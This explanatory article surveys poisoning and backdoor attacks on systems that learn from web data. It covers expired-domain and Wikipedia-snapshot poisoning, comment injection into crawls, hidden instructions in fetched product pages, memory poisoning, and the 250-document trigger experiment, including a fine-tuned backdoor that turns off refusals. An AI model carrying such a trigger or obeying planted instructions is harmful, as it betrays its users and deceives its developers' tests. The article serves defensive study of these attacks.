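# Security risks of machine-learning systems that learn from online data

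## How systems learn and infer from online data

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from examples, which it learns from using a procedure that programmers write. For many systems, the examples come from the internet, as does much of the material the software later looks up to answer questions. Strangers write most of this material, including product descriptions, customer reviews and encyclopedia articles. Someone who expects a system to process their text can write it to change what the system does, without breaking into the system.

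The study of this kind of manipulation is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the field as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems.

Suppose a large retailer's website has a shopping assistant that its developers trained on text from the web. Customers rate its answers, and the developers use the ratings to adjust it. When a customer asks for a quiet kettle, the assistant fetches product pages and reviews to help it answer. It also keeps notes on past chats, so its later suggestions can suit the customer's small kitchen. Real products are similar. Amazon says its assistant, called Rufus until 13 May 2026 and Alexa for Shopping since, draws on the product catalogue, customer reviews, community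 questions and answers, and information from across the web. The trade magazine Chain Store Age lists an account memory among the assistant's newer features. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the assistant also uses articles from publications such as *Good Housekeeping* and *Vogue*, and it can make purchases, so a bad answer may cost the customer money.

### Weights, training and inference

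The core of the assistant is a model, which the OECD explainer *What is AI?* describes as the component a system uses to get from inputs to outputs. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

Training sets the weights. At the start they are random and the predictions are worthless. The training program takes a passage from the data, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually follows, and computes an error, the loss. For language models the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true next word. Suppose a review reads "this kettle is very quiet", and after the first four words the model gives "quiet" a probability of 0.02. The loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9.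 The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each one a small step in the helpful direction:

new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the loss

If a training step raises the probability of "quiet" to 0.03, the loss falls to about 3.5. Over a huge number of such steps, the model learns grammar, facts about kettles and the habits of people who write reviews.

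The calculation that updates a model's weights does not take into account who wrote a sentence or whether it is true. A review that the manufacturer paid for changes the weights through the same calculation as an honest one. Developers could in principle check their sources first, but the volume of text makes this impractical. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of text to make the best use of the computing power used to train it. Developers therefore collect text automatically from a wide range of public sources.

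This first round, pre-training, produces a model that can continue a text but does poorly as a shop assistant. In post-training, developers first train the model on written examples of good answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and use the comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with the second model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to techniques applied after the initial training. There are far fewer examples and ratings than there is web text, but they probably matter more to an attacker than their volume suggests.

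After training, the weights stay fixed and the retailer deploys the model. Computing an output from a new input is called inference. The software combines the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's question, the fetched pages and the stored notes into one long input, called the context. The model's answer depends on both the weights and the context, and an outsider may be able to influence either.

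The word "inference" has a wider sense in law. Recital 12 of the EU's AI Act uses it for both obtaining outputs and deriving models from data. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) place obtaining outputs mainly in a system's "use phase" and deriving models mainly in its "building phase". On that reading, inference includes what engineers call training. The engineers' distinction between training and inference is more useful for security because an attack on training, unlike an attack at inference, changes the model's weights.

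Some systems continue to learn after release. In online learning, new data repeatedly updates the weights while people use the system. The AI Act uses the term "adaptiveness" for a capacity to change during use, and under the Commission's guidelines a system may have this capacity but need not. An adapted system may give a different result for the same input. Read literally, that description might also cover an assistant whose notes change while its weights do not, although one could count the notes as part of the input. According to the OECD's explainer, regulators should care about adaptation after release because it can invalidate the assurances the developer gave at release. To restore them, the developer would have to vouch for every future version of the system under every possible sequence of future data, some of which strangers will write.

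### What a virtual environment is

Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, an AI system generates outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". None of the article's 68 definitions is for "virtual environment". Recital 12 helps a little by equating environments with the contexts in which AI systems operate. The European Commission's guidelines are more concrete, contrasting tangible objects, such as a robot arm, with virtual environments "including digital spaces, data flows, and software ecosystems". On this reading, a web shop, a social media platform and a company's shared files all count as virtual environments, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act with authority.

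The EU wording covers a system's influence on its environment, but manipulation runs from the environment to the system. An American statutory definition, reproduced in the *Glossary* of NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, covers this second direction by describing AI systems as using inputs to "perceive real and virtual environments". Combining the two definitions gives the meaning of "virtual environment" that matters for security, which is the digital surroundings that a system takes data from or acts on. A system often does both with the same surroundings. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of film recommendations, which change what viewers like, which in turn changes later recommendations. A shopping assistant could behave in the same way. If it recommends a kettle, more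 people buy and review it, and the reviews feed into later answers.

A self-driving car sees the street through its cameras, so an attacker who wants it to misread a stop sign has to alter the sign or the scene around it. This is an example of evasion, which means crafting a single input so that an unchanged model gets it wrong. Evasion is also possible with digital inputs, but physical evasion requires altering something at a particular place, while a product page published from anywhere can reach every system that fetches it.

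Simulated worlds are digital, as websites are, but the developer builds them and outsiders ordinarily cannot write in them. Developers may train a robot's control program in simulation before connecting it to a machine. Article 3 mentions a "simulated environment" only to distinguish it from testing in real-world conditions. A web shop is both virtual and real, because customers spend real money and receive parcels. The OECD's 2023 revision of its definition fits this better than the earlier text, because it replaced "real or virtual environments" with "physical or virtual environments".

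### Four channels for outside data

Outside data reaches the shopping assistant through its training data, user feedback, retrieved content and stored memory. These channels differ in who can write to them and how long the data affects the assistant.

| Channel | Who can write to it | When the effect appears | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who can publish on a page that the developer's software collects | After the next training run and the release of the new model | As long as the model stays in use, unless later training removes it |
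| User feedback | Any customer who can rate answers; raters whom the developer hires | After the developer next trains on the ratings, which can be soon in online learning | Until later training outweighs it |
| Retrieved content | Sellers, reviewers and publishers of the pages that the software fetches | At once, in the answer to a question that brings up the page | For that answer, and again each time the software fetches the page |
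| Stored memory | The customer; indirectly, the author of any page from which the assistant takes a note | When the software next supplies the note to the model, often in a later chat | Until someone deletes the note or the software overwrites it |

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with the data a system learns from. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes in a survey of earlier work that an outsider can poison pre-training data with no more than a web page. It treats poisoning at later stages as harder because the attacker needs access to some later part of the training or deployment pipeline. This holds for a closed set of example answers written by a developer's own staff, but less so for ratings. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may deliberately gather data for these stages from large numbers of people. If a shop trains a system on its customers' ratings,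 an attacker needs only a customer account.

Online content can affect a system's answers much faster through retrieval than through training. The author of a product page can edit it and affect answers the same day, including by hiding instructions in it for the assistant to follow. The effect also ends sooner, because the assistant can no longer fetch the page once the retailer takes it down. Deleting a document from a training set after training does not remove its effect on the model, because its contribution is spread across the weights along with those of all the other documents. The sure way to remove that contribution is to train again without the document, either from the beginning or from a version saved before the model trained on it.

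Stored memory combines some of the speed of retrieval with some of the persistence of training. An attacker usually cannot access a customer's stored memory directly, but the assistant may write a false or hostile entry itself after processing a page that the attacker prepared. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, traces one such entry in Letta, a software framework for assistants with long-term memory. An instruction about email entered the memory in the first session, and the software was still supplying it to the model before the twentieth, because Letta always includes that part of the memory in the input. This single case shows that an entry can long outlast the conversation that produced it, but not how long such entries usually last.

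### The attacker and the three security properties

Computer security has long classified harms by the property an attacker damages: confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, adapts these properties to learning systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can get at the data, the algorithm and the model. It fails if a planted page leads the shopping assistant to disclose a customer's address. Integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, and it fails if paid reviews make the assistant recommend a bad kettle. Availability means that authorised parties can use the system, and it fails if junk data makes the assistant useless to everybody.

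Most manipulation through online data targets integrity, and definitions of integrity differ on whether a violation requires an unauthorised change. That test is hard to apply when a dishonest review shifts the weights of a retailer's assistant, because every customer has permission to post a review. One can argue that the reviewer had no permission to alter the model, but the retailer chose to train on the page. The U.S. Code's *§3542. Definitions* (2011), from the federal law on government information security as it then stood, instead defines integrity as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction". A change can be improper even if the person who made it was allowed to write on the page. Vassilev and colleagues leave out permission and define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and in line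 with the attacker's. These broader definitions suit learning systems better, since a test of permission alone could miss the dishonest review.

The typical attacker on a system of this kind can write to at least one source that the system draws on. They can use the assistant as any customer does, but they have no staff password and cannot change the training code or the weights. In the vocabulary of Vassilev and colleagues, they have "training data control" over a small part of the data, or "resource control" over documents that the model will process at inference, but neither "model control" nor "source code control". They also know little about how the system works inside, which researchers call a black-box setting. Laboratory studies sometimes give the attacker full knowledge instead, to test a defence against the worst case, and an anonymous reviewer may not be able to repeat their results.

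Ordinary hacking usually depends on a mistake in the code. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program reserves a fixed amount of memory for an input but fails to check the input's length. An input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite the program's instructions or the addresses that control what runs next. The attacker gains powers the owner never granted, but a programmer can fix the flaw by adding the missing check. A successful poisoning attack may involve no faulty code to correct, because the training program lowered the loss on the data it received, as designed.

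Siva Kumar and colleagues make the same contrast attack by attack. Of the eleven deliberate attacks in their catalogue, they mark seven, including poisoning and altered inputs, as involving no violation of access in the traditional technological sense. The four that do involve one include buffer overflows, tampering with a model while a customer downloads it, and backdoors, meaning planted behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is in the input. Backdoors are on this list only because the catalogue assumes that a dishonest supplier builds them in. An outsider planting one through web text falls under poisoning instead. The classification is tentative; of poisoning, they write that "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system". It is also a technical classification, which does not settle what a court would decide.

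Hidden instructions resemble traditional hacking more closely than poisoning does. Vassilev and colleagues compare them to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a surname, and the program runs them because it has mixed data with commands. The standard fix is to send the commands and the data separately. A language model receives both in a single stream of text, so its developers cannot simply apply the same fix.

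## What data poisoning is and how little of it can be enough

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering data that a system learns from in order to change its later behaviour. For example, if a retailer trains its shopping assistant on a product page that an attacker has altered, the attacker's text can affect customers whose questions never bring up that page.

An attempt can count as poisoning even if the data are true or the attempt fails. Removing data also counts as altering it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all of the published work inserts or substitutes text, and calls deletion understudied. A seller could attempt deletion without access to the retailer's computers, by reporting honest one-star reviews as abusive until the moderators remove them.

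Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use the word "poisoning" inconsistently. Some apply it only to attacks that change the training data, which the victim then uses to train a model. Others include attacks in which the attacker also alters the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. Fendley and colleagues call the second kind "model poisoning" and reserve "data poisoning" for attacks through the data alone.

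### Noise, bias, evasion and tampering

A customer who means to give a kettle five stars but accidentally clicks on one adds an error to the training data. Such mistakes affect good and bad kettles alike, so with enough ratings the better kettle still comes out ahead. An attacker, however, can put every error where it does the most damage.

Biased data differs from poisoned data because nobody skewed it to change the model. For example, angry customers may write more reviews than contented ones, and a model trained on those reviews will underrate kettles in general. Siva Kumar and colleagues similarly distinguish intentional failures, which an active adversary causes, from unintentional ones. A model learns from both kinds of data in the same way, but the difference matters when the developer responds. A correction for the excess of angry reviews will probably keep working, but a rival who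 is poisoning the data can study the correction and post different reviews.

An evasion attack does not change the model's weights, so it does not affect the answer to the next customer's question. A backdoor attack requires the attacker to plant a behaviour during training and then supply the trigger when the model is in use.

Tampering with a model means changing its weights directly, as a dishonest supplier can. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model and send a central server updates to its weights instead of their data, so a participant can tamper with the model by sending a false update. Someone who can only publish web pages cannot tamper with a model in either way.

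Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The table lists the main classes from their March 2025 edition.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Stage | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data | Training | Worse answers across the board |
| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data | Training | A wrong answer on a few chosen inputs |
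| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data, and later inputs | Training and use | The attacker's chosen behaviour whenever the trigger appears |
| Model poisoning | The weights, or updates to them | Training or supply | General damage, or a wrong answer on chosen inputs |
| Evasion | An input | Use | A wrong answer on that input |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content that the system reads | Use | Disruption, manipulated answers or leaked data |
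| Privacy attacks | Often only the queries sent to the model | Use | Disclosure of training data or of the model's details |

Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026. Its abstract refers to "SI systems", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition had "AI systems". According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, which take actions on a user's behalf, and adds an index of attacks on them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so the 2025 edition is still the latest final one.

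### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Suppose a rival wants the assistant to underrate one kettle. The rival chooses some reviews to post, and the retailer's training program then looks for weights that fit the honest reviews and the planted ones together. To choose well, the rival has to predict what the training program will do with the mixture. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Let *D* be the honest data, *P* the planted data, θ the weights, *L* the loss, and *G* a measure of how well the result serves the attacker:

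attacker: choose *P* to maximise *G*(θ\*)

learner: θ\* = the θ that minimises *L*(θ; *D* and *P* together)

The attacker also faces limits on *P*, such as the number of accounts available or the rule that a rating must be a whole number from one to five.

An attacker who wants to make the model less accurate overall sets *G* to its average error on clean inputs. An attacker who wants to change the answer about one kettle can instead set *G* to the probability that the model gives the desired answer to that question. The learner's line is the same in both cases.

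Solving the problem exactly is rarely practical. Evaluating each candidate for *P* requires a training run, and an outsider seldom has the honest data or the training code. Attackers with partial knowledge usually rely on what Vassilev and colleagues call transferability, which means preparing the poison against a substitute model and using it on the real one. A cruder method, label flipping, skips the optimisation and submits examples with wrong labels. It requires almost no knowledge of the system, but it may take a large percentage of the data to do general damage. The formula therefore describes the best an attacker could do, and most will fall short of it.

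### General damage, chosen targets and honest labels

Early poisoning research aimed at general damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters that estimate from past messages how strongly each word indicates spam. Researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate email. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as suspicious and blocked more legitimate email, and people switch off a filter that blocks too much of it.

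Poisoning can do great damage to a system that predicts a quantity. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicted doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. When researchers added malicious samples at a rate of 8%, the predicted dose changed by 75.06% for half of the patients. A developer has a fair chance of noticing damage this large because it shows up in the standard measures of accuracy.

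A targeted attack changes the model's answer on only a few inputs, so a test of overall accuracy will probably miss it. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". An attacker can also target a whole subgroup, such as every kettle under a litre, without affecting the rest. The distinction between general and targeted attacks comes from systems that assign labels, and it fits language models less well. Fendley and colleagues note that an attacker may want a model to insert a certain word or include an insult in its output, neither of which involves swapping one label for another.

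Attacks also differ in whether the planted data has wrong labels. In the simplest targeted attack, the attacker submits a few examples with the label they want the model to learn. In a clean-label attack, the attacker does not control the labels. Someone who submits a file to a malware-detection service is normally in this position, because antivirus software decides whether to label the file as malicious.

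Correctly labelled data can still poison a model. The planted messages in the spam experiment, for example, really were spam. With images, an attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that people still label it correctly, while the model's internal representation of it moves close to that of a different picture, the target. Training on the photograph then makes the model more likely to give the target the photograph's label. Vassilev and colleagues call this type of attack "feature collision". In the shop, a rival could buy ten kettles and write a truthful review of the only noisy one. A moderator who checked that review for accuracy would find no errors. Vassilev and colleagues write that clean-label backdoor attacks, which use correctly labelled data, typically need more poisoned samples.

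### Three worked examples

The poisoned share of the data is an obvious measure of danger, and a few small calculations show where it works.

Take a thousand measurements that average zero, and a learner that has to summarise them in one number. If it minimises the total squared error, the number it arrives at is the mean. An attacker adds ten values of 100, about 1% of the enlarged set:

new mean = (1,000 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 1,010 ≈ 0.99

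A single value of 1,000 would have nearly the same effect, and if nothing limits the size of a value, one is enough to move the mean anywhere. The damage depends heavily on the loss that the developer chose. A learner that minimises the total absolute error arrives at the median, the middle value of the sorted list, instead of the mean. Ten extra values at the top move the middle by only five places, which raises the median by about 0.013 if the measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Even with 999 planted values, the median would still be an honest measurement, though the largest one.

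Ratings have a ceiling. A kettle has 1,000 ratings with an average of 3.0, and the manufacturer adds fifty false five-star ratings:

new average = (1,000 × 3.0 + 50 × 5) / 1,050 ≈ 3.10

The poisoned share is almost five times as large as in the first example, but the average rises by only about a tenth of a star. The rise equals the poisoned share multiplied by the distance from the honest average to the maximum, here 0.048 × 2. To reach 4.0, the manufacturer would need a thousand false ratings, as many as the honest ones. A tenth of a star can still be worth buying if the shop sorts kettles by rating and the next kettle up has 3.05, because the manufacturer's kettle would move above it.

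The third learner is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and gives each new item the label of the most similar one. Suppose a marketplace uses one with a million labelled listings to screen for counterfeits. A counterfeiter who plans to sell a fake kettle first plants a listing that is labelled "genuine" and resembles the planned listing more closely than any other record does. When the fake goes on sale, the planted record is its nearest neighbour, so the classifier labels the fake genuine. The planted record makes up about 0.0001% of the data. It affects other listings only if it is nearest to them too, so a test on ordinary listings would almost certainly miss it. If the classifier took a majority vote among the five nearest records, the counterfeiter would need three planted listings instead of one. The "genuine" label could even be correct, if the planted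 listing offered a real kettle with the words and pictures that the fake would later use.

This last example favours the attacker. A neural network combines the influence of many examples, so one planted record will usually change its answers much less. But the example shows that no fixed percentage of poison is small enough to rule out a targeted attack. The poisoned share limits the damage to an average of bounded ratings, but it is a poor measure of the danger from a targeted attack, because the result depends mostly on how much honest data there is close to the target. Similarly, the number of poisoned samples needed to attack a subgroup is proportional to the subgroup's size, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Absolute numbers may also be a better guide than percentages for language models, since Anand (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that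 fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead one.

### The limit that Kearns and Li proved

The malicious share of the data does limit overall accuracy. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that must find an unknown yes-or-no rule, such as which kettles are quiet, from labelled examples. Each example has probability *m* of coming from an adversary, who can supply any example they like, and is otherwise honest. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of honest examples and the learner's internal state. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, its final rule is wrong on less than a fraction *e* of the quiet kettles and less than *e* of the loud ones. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this once *m* reaches *e*/(1 + *e*).

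Their proof needs only four items, which we can call kettles A, B, C and D. A is known to be quiet and D is known to be loud. One of B and C is quiet and the other is loud, and the learner has to find out which. Let *e* be 10%, so the limit is 0.1/1.1, or one in eleven. Nine in ten honest examples of quiet kettles show A, and the rest show whichever of B and C is quiet. Nine in ten honest examples of loud kettles show D, and the rest show whichever of B and C is loud.

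Suppose B is the quiet one. The adversary uses every turn to present C as quiet or B as loud. Of eleven examples labeled "quiet", on average nine show A, one is an honest example of B, and one is a planted C. Of eleven labeled "loud", nine show D, one is an honest example of C, and one is a planted B. If C is the quiet one, the adversary does the reverse and the proportions are the same. The learner therefore has no evidence for choosing between the two rules, however many such examples it sees. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 10% of the quiet kettles and 10% of the loud ones, which fails the requirement of less than 10%. An adversary with a larger share can produce the same proportions by behaving honestly part of the time.

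When *e* is small, the limit is close to *e*. A learner can guarantee an error below 1% only if the malicious share stays below about 0.99%. If 1% of the data is malicious, no learner can guarantee an error of 1.01% or less.

The theorem holds for any amount of data, any computing power and any learning method. It requires only that the set of possible rules include two that disagree in the way the kettle example requires. Its strong assumptions concern the adversary and the honest data. The learner has to cope with every possible distribution of honest examples, including one in which B and C are exactly as rare as the adversary needs. A rival with a few customer accounts knows far less than this adversary, so the theorem does not imply that poisoning 1% of reviews will cause an error of 1% in a real shop.

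Random errors are much easier to tolerate. *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) gives an efficient method for learning one important class of logical rules that works whenever random mistakes affect fewer than half of the labels. If chance flips 40% of the labels, each kettle still has the right label in about six out of ten examples, and with enough examples the majority is reliable. The adversary defeats this majority by concentrating all the errors on B and C.

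Learning is often still possible below the limit. Kearns and Li showed that when the set of possible rules is finite and the malicious share *m* is less than a quarter of the target error *e*, a learner with enough examples can succeed by choosing any rule that disagrees with at most a fraction *e*/2 of them. With 1% malicious data, any target error above 4% is therefore attainable in principle, but finding a suitable rule may take impractically long. Learning also takes more data closer to the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number of examples required grows at least in proportion to *e*/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the malicious share and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples *e*/Δ².

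A learner that sees only positive examples can be far more vulnerable to poisoning than one that also sees negative examples. Kearns and Li studied rules that depend only on how many of *n* yes-or-no features an item has. For a target error rate of *e*, their method for learning from both kinds of example tolerates a malicious share of up to *e*/8, regardless of *n*. With positive examples alone, no method can tolerate a malicious share of *e*/(*n* − 1). For 101 features and a target error rate of 10%, these shares are 1.25% and 0.1%. A shop that trains only on purchases or thumbs-up ratings is in a loosely similar position, though its model will not follow rules this simple.

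The adversary in the theorem cannot choose which honest examples to replace, because they are picked at random. An attacker who adds reviews to a site is in much the same position. Someone who can get selected honest reviews removed has more power. Theorists call this stronger model "nasty noise". In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two models for learners with realistic computing power. They found a "dramatic difference" between learners that must cope with any distribution of honest data and learners that face one fixed distribution.

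The theorem applies to yes-or-no rules and does not carry over directly to a model that writes text. It also limits only the average error across all quiet kettles or all loud ones. A classifier that is wrong about one listing in a million meets any ordinary accuracy target, even if that listing is the one the counterfeiter chose. Protecting individual answers requires a different kind of guarantee, which certified defences are meant to provide.

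## Hidden behaviour planted in language models through web text

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Suppose a kettle manufacturer publishes a large number of web pages on which praise for its own kettles always follows a made-up word, "brimlock". If a retailer trains its shopping assistant on those pages, the assistant may learn to praise these kettles whenever "brimlock" is in its input and otherwise answer as before. The manufacturer can then supply the trigger by adding the word to a product page that the assistant fetches.

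### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Developers usually test a model by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions, and the score can reveal a backdoor only if some of the questions contain the trigger. If one ordinary question in a million contained the trigger, a test of 10,000 questions would have about a 1% chance of including it. If the trigger is a made-up word, the chance is practically zero, and developers cannot add the word to the test because they do not know it.

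In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made models write gibberish after a trigger. Without the trigger, they could not tell the poisoned models' output from clean models' output. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

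A trigger can also be text that people type during ordinary work. One of the triggers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which someone at Anthropic might well include in a routine request. An attacker who chooses such a trigger doesn't need to do anything once the model is in use, and another company's tests will probably miss the trigger.

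Developers could search the training data for a planted behaviour instead of testing the model for it, but the behaviour may not appear in the data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour in language models using training text in which that behaviour never appears. Their aim was benign, to let the owner of a dataset find out whether somebody has trained a model on it.

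### How outsiders' text gets into a training set

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways an outsider with little money could do so.

The first attack exploits expired web domains. Large image collections are too big and legally awkward to distribute as files, so their publishers release a list of web addresses and captions instead. People who train on the collection download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 (0.01%) of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. To test whether so few would matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000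 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of the collection and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted. They also bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, and answered each request with an error message.

The second method depends on timing. Developers who want Wikipedia's text use its published snapshots, which Wikipedia took on the 1st and 20th of each month at the time of the study. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article, and edit the article just before. The edit would remain in the snapshot even if volunteers soon undid it on the site. From 18 months of edit history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered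 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker below that figure. Smaller editions were often more exposed, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3% among the languages they examined.

Six of the image collections have since started publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does, and the most popular download tool can check it. The check also rejects pictures that changed for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files, because website owners resize and re-encode their pictures. Three newer collections came out without hashes after the study appeared. Carlini and colleagues also told Wikipedia about the timing problem and suggested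 copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until editors had reviewed it.

Neither remedy helps much with ordinary web pages, which have no trusted original to compare against. Most open training sets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment that an attacker posts under somebody else's article would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, the software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality:

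chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who picked pages at random would therefore have to try about 750 for each comment that got through. Graf and colleagues warn that the estimated share of pages open to comments may be too high, since an archived page does not show whether the site blocks automated posting. However, an attacker can skip pages that plainly take no comments. Advertisements proved useless for planting text because the crawler does not save their text.

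DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit found material in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models. The articles reached Common Crawl by the same route that text designed to plant a backdoor would take, though they are not a backdoor themselves.

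### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers generally stated the number of documents an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. This implied that larger models would be harder to poison because they have larger training sets. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, using what they describe as the largest pre-training poisoning experiments to date.

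The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from the effect of a bigger model. They trained each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

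The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger. According to Anthropic, whose staff took part in the work, the trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pre-training, without first turning the model into a chatbot.

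Their measure was perplexity, which comes from the same −ln *p* as the training loss:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p* over the tokens)

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with the trigger and without it, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random text. A text in which every token had a probability of 0.02 would have a perplexity of 50. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by then the text had visibly deteriorated.

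With 250 documents the attack succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. With 100 documents it did not succeed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training text, that works out as follows:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
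| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not visibly weaken the poison. One likely reason is that the clean text never contains the trigger, so the model cannot learn from it what should follow the trigger. The counterfeiter's planted listing worked for a similar reason, since no honest listing was as close to the target. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

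The researchers checked the pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its training on various mixtures of clean and poisoned text. The number of poisoned examples again affected the attack's success far more than their share of the training data. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned text to learn the behaviour.

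The fine-tuning runs tested a later stage, when developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. The planted behaviour was more dangerous in these runs. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. When they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public interface. It is less clear how an outsider would gain access to this kind of data. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who write it, but say that nobody has studied very closely how practical this would be.

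Claims about the experiment have often gone beyond its results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data, and that the leading models are far larger than 13 billion weights. The result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

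The number 250 also does not apply directly to web comments. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues found, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into a training set, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. But their planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker who had to match the total amount of poisoned text would need many times more comments. Gibberish may also be removed before training, because some developers have a model rewrite web text first. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, it removed the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

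### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A model goes through several more rounds of training before customers use it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic versions of those rounds. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* says they showed that the backdoors survived two of the rounds, but Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess this. They did find that further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor.

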